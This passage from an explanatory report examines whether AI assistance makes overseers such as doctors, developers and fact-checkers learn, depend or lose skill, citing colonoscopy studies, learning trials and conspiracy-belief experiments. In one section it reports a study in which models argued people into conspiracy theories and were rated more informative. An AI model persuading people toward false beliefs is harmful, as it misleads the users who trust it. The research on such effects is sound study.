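The law students who checked debt cases used their assistant for two hours at most, but a court clerk would use it every working day for years. Over that time, the clerk might learn from it what a faulty file looks like, or might stop looking for faults it doesn't flag. As with debiasing training, we need to know whether the benefit lasts, and how well people judge once they no longer have the assistant.

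### Telling learning, dependence and loss apart

People who use an assistant for months may learn from it and judge better alone than they did before. They may come to depend on it, judging better with it but no better than before without it. Or they may lose skill and judge worse alone than they did before.

To find out which has happened, researchers can test people alone, give a random half of them the assistant for some months, and then test everyone alone again on new problems. The effect of using the assistant is

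$$(A_2 - A_1) - (C_2 - C_1)$$

where A₁ and A₂ are the unaided scores of the group with the assistant before and after the period of use, and C₁ and C₂ are the scores of the control group. Suppose that developers catch 60% of planted errors at the start, and that the control group reaches 64% through ordinary practice.

| Outcome | Alone, before | With the assistant | Alone, after | Effect of use |
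|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 60% | 80% | 72% | +8 points |
| Dependence | 60% | 80% | 64% | 0 |
| Loss of skill | 60% | 80% | 54% | −10 points |

Without the control group, the developers in the middle row would seem to have learned something from the assistant. The same problem arises in Google DeepMind's experiments, where the practised fact-checkers' unaided judgment had improved by the third round, but nobody can say whether the AI contributed.

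Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a protocol of this kind for fact-checking and warns against two misreadings. The first is to treat a lower score without the assistant as a loss of skill. The developers in the middle row score 16 points lower when the assistant is switched off, but they haven't lost any skill, because they are as good alone as the control group. The second is to assume that a group that falls behind the control group has got worse. If the developers with the assistant had improved from 60% to 61%, they would be 3 points behind people who had practised alone, but only because they had missed some practice. Missed practice matters most for trainees, while an experienced overseer has more to fear from an actual decline.

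### Colonoscopy in Poland

Most of the worry about loss of skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Doctors perform colonoscopies partly to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and patients whose doctors have higher rates are better protected against cancer.

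In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The centres used it on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | Not yet introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
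| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after the AI was introduced. With the AI, doctors found adenomas more often than they did without it in the same months, but less often than they had before it arrived. Neither of these differences is statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the AI improved detection.

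The study had no comparison group of centres that went without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have hurried more. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly altered the result, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) calls differences between the two sets of patients a major concern and points out that the time spent looking can strongly affect detection.

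Detection also fell much more among the five female doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 male doctors, from 25.2% to 22.4%. The drop among the men could easily be chance. There is no obvious reason AI would affect women's skill so much more, and regression to the mean seems a likelier explanation for at least part of the difference. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility about the centres that started with the highest rates.

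Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months of data can't establish that the doctors lost skill. They averaged almost 28 years of experience and still did about half their colonoscopies without AI, so they are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" on days without AI. Their attention might recover within days of removing the AI, whereas they would have to relearn lost knowledge.

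### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compares 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian doctors performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in each phase.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
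|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for patients in the last phase being older and differing in other ways, the less experienced doctors were back where they started. Without that adjustment, they seemed to have kept part of their gain. Their improvement depended on having the AI, and they neither learned from it nor lost skill. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last. The experienced doctors got no detectable benefit from the AI and showed no clear decline after using it.

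For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure, 0.69, is outside that range, so a loss that large is unlikely here, but a drop from 28% to about 23% would still fit the data. This study had no control group either. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

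Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any decline may disappear once they stop using it. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), makes this explanation less convincing. One centre put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Polish result as an early signal, and it should be given no more weight than that because two later results point the other way.

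Skills may fade more when people stop practising altogether. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Trattner cites research which found that pilots' rarely practised skills declined, especially mental ones such as navigation and remembering procedures. Overseers rely mostly on mental skills.

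### Learning with AI

Several trials have randomly assigned people to AI help, which removes most of the doubts about the colonoscopy studies. But these trials were much shorter, and most tested whether people learned something new rather than whether they kept what they already knew.

In one of these studies, researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. Lenharo reports that the engineers with AI averaged 50% on a quiz about the task, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which is close to what a developer must do when an agent proposes a bad command.

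*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in maths practice, then 17% worse than the control group in an exam without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, and the researchers took the AI away from one group without warning after only minutes of use. That group then solved fewer problems and gave up more readily. People don't forget how to do fractions within minutes, so the effect on motivation may matter more here than any effect on skill.

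*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two other trials, which had opposite results. In one, by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In the other, by Barcaui with 120 people, chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower than other students on a surprise test 45 days later.

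How people use the assistant may explain much of the disagreement. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains went mainly to people who asked for explanations, while people who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they lost access to it. In the fraction experiments, the harm was mainly to people who asked for solutions instead of hints. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener learners. Bastani and colleagues provide firmer evidence because they also tested a version of GPT-4 designed as a tutor, which Trattner reports largely avoided the harm.

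A few results on judgment itself are encouraging. Trattner cites an experiment on recommending exercises, in which people made better decisions alone after the AI had explained its choice by contrasting it with an alternative. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study used existing records and covered only six doctors.

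The results are less encouraging for fact-checking, which is closer to an overseer's work. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, which Trattner also describes, people judged claims better while talking to an AI. Over the weeks, however, their accuracy before each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims just after using the AI declined. The study had no group without AI, so the decline may have another cause. Still, it resembles BIT's result, in which the benefit of Pip's advice disappeared when people faced two more problems alone.

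None of this shows whether a chatbot could teach people to forecast, to judge how sure they should be, or to resist a bias. It could offer the long practice and quick feedback that probably made the semester of critical thinking work, but the trials in mathematics and programming suggest that it would have to withhold answers to do so.

### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

A conversation with an AI can have a lasting effect on what people believe. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. Among people whose theory it argued against, belief in the theory fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later.

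*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the article. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers told the journal they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently. Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 people in September 2026, and both main findings remain. Only the first of the two experiments, with 748 people, had the two-month follow-up.

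Two months is a long time for a single conversation to matter, but a person can hold on to a changed belief without reasoning any better. Suppose an assistant convinces the developer that a folder called "cache" holds nightly exports. Two months later, the developer may still know this and protect the folder, yet approve the deletion of a folder called "tmp" on another server without opening it. To test their reasoning, we would have to have them judge a new folder without an assistant.

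Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell, which is some evidence of a wider effect. People may have become better at weighing evidence, or they may just find conspiracies less plausible in general.

Later experiments favour an explanation based on information. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes one at a time, with 2,193 participants in total. The effect survived when they told participants that the AI meant to persuade them, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to argue without facts or evidence. If one message is enough, people probably aren't practising a skill they could use later.

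The same method can also make beliefs less accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 people who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and people found the ones promoting a theory more informative. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. Vicente and Matute's volunteers likewise kept making an AI's mistake after its suggestions had stopped, so whether a lasting effect is good depends on what the assistant tells people.

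### Overrating one's own ability

An assistant can also hide how good its user is. In the table of invented developers, everyone catches 80% of errors with the assistant, whether they are learning or losing skill. Someone judging their ability by their recent work would see the same record in all three cases.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) shows how misleading such a record can be. People solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. They did systematically better with the AI than they did afterwards. In the last phase, people who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

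That finding is about people's scores, not how they rated themselves. The British Society of Echocardiography's *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* warns that AI may give people with limited expertise unwarranted confidence, but this is a concern, not a result. In the experiment with 20 minutes of research per question, people did grow more confident in the AI's wrong answers, but overconfidence in a particular answer may not extend to their own ability.

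Lenharo cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. But doctors can't learn from a general worry whether their own detection rate has slipped, just as people can't learn from a general warning about bias how biased they are. Doctors would need a test without the AI to find out.

### When the assistant fails

One objection is that lost skill matters little if a better tool is always available. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they don't need to, because the technology can handle many of those complications.

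A modest improvement in an AI assistant can make up for a large loss of human skill. Suppose an agent proposes 100 dangerous commands, the assistant blocks 89, and the developer catches half of the other 11. About 5.5 get through. If the developer's skill declines until they catch only 30%, 7.7 get through. But if the assistant blocked 95, only 3.5 would get through even with the less skilled developer, fewer than before the decline.

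When the assistant is unavailable, all 100 commands reach the developer, and the decline in skill raises the number that get through from 50 to 70. Eric Poon, a health information officer at Duke Health, said at the meeting where Chehade spoke that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable".

Oversight also differs from Chehade's example, in which surgeons could let old skills go because new tools took over the emergencies that had required them. The emergency an overseer must handle is a mistake by the assistant itself, which can happen while the assistant is switched on and apparently working. Responding to the Polish study in comments published by the Science Media Centre, one expert said that some people will ask who cares about lost skill if doctors find more cancer, while others will answer that a biased AI without supervision could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

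A second AI system could take over the overseer's job, as newer surgical tools took over from open surgery, but only if it didn't make the same mistakes as the first. Otherwise someone still has to be able to check the first system's work without help. Working without the assistant from time to time would give overseers practice and let their employer measure their unaided skill. However, the Polish doctors' detection fell even though they worked without AI on many days.
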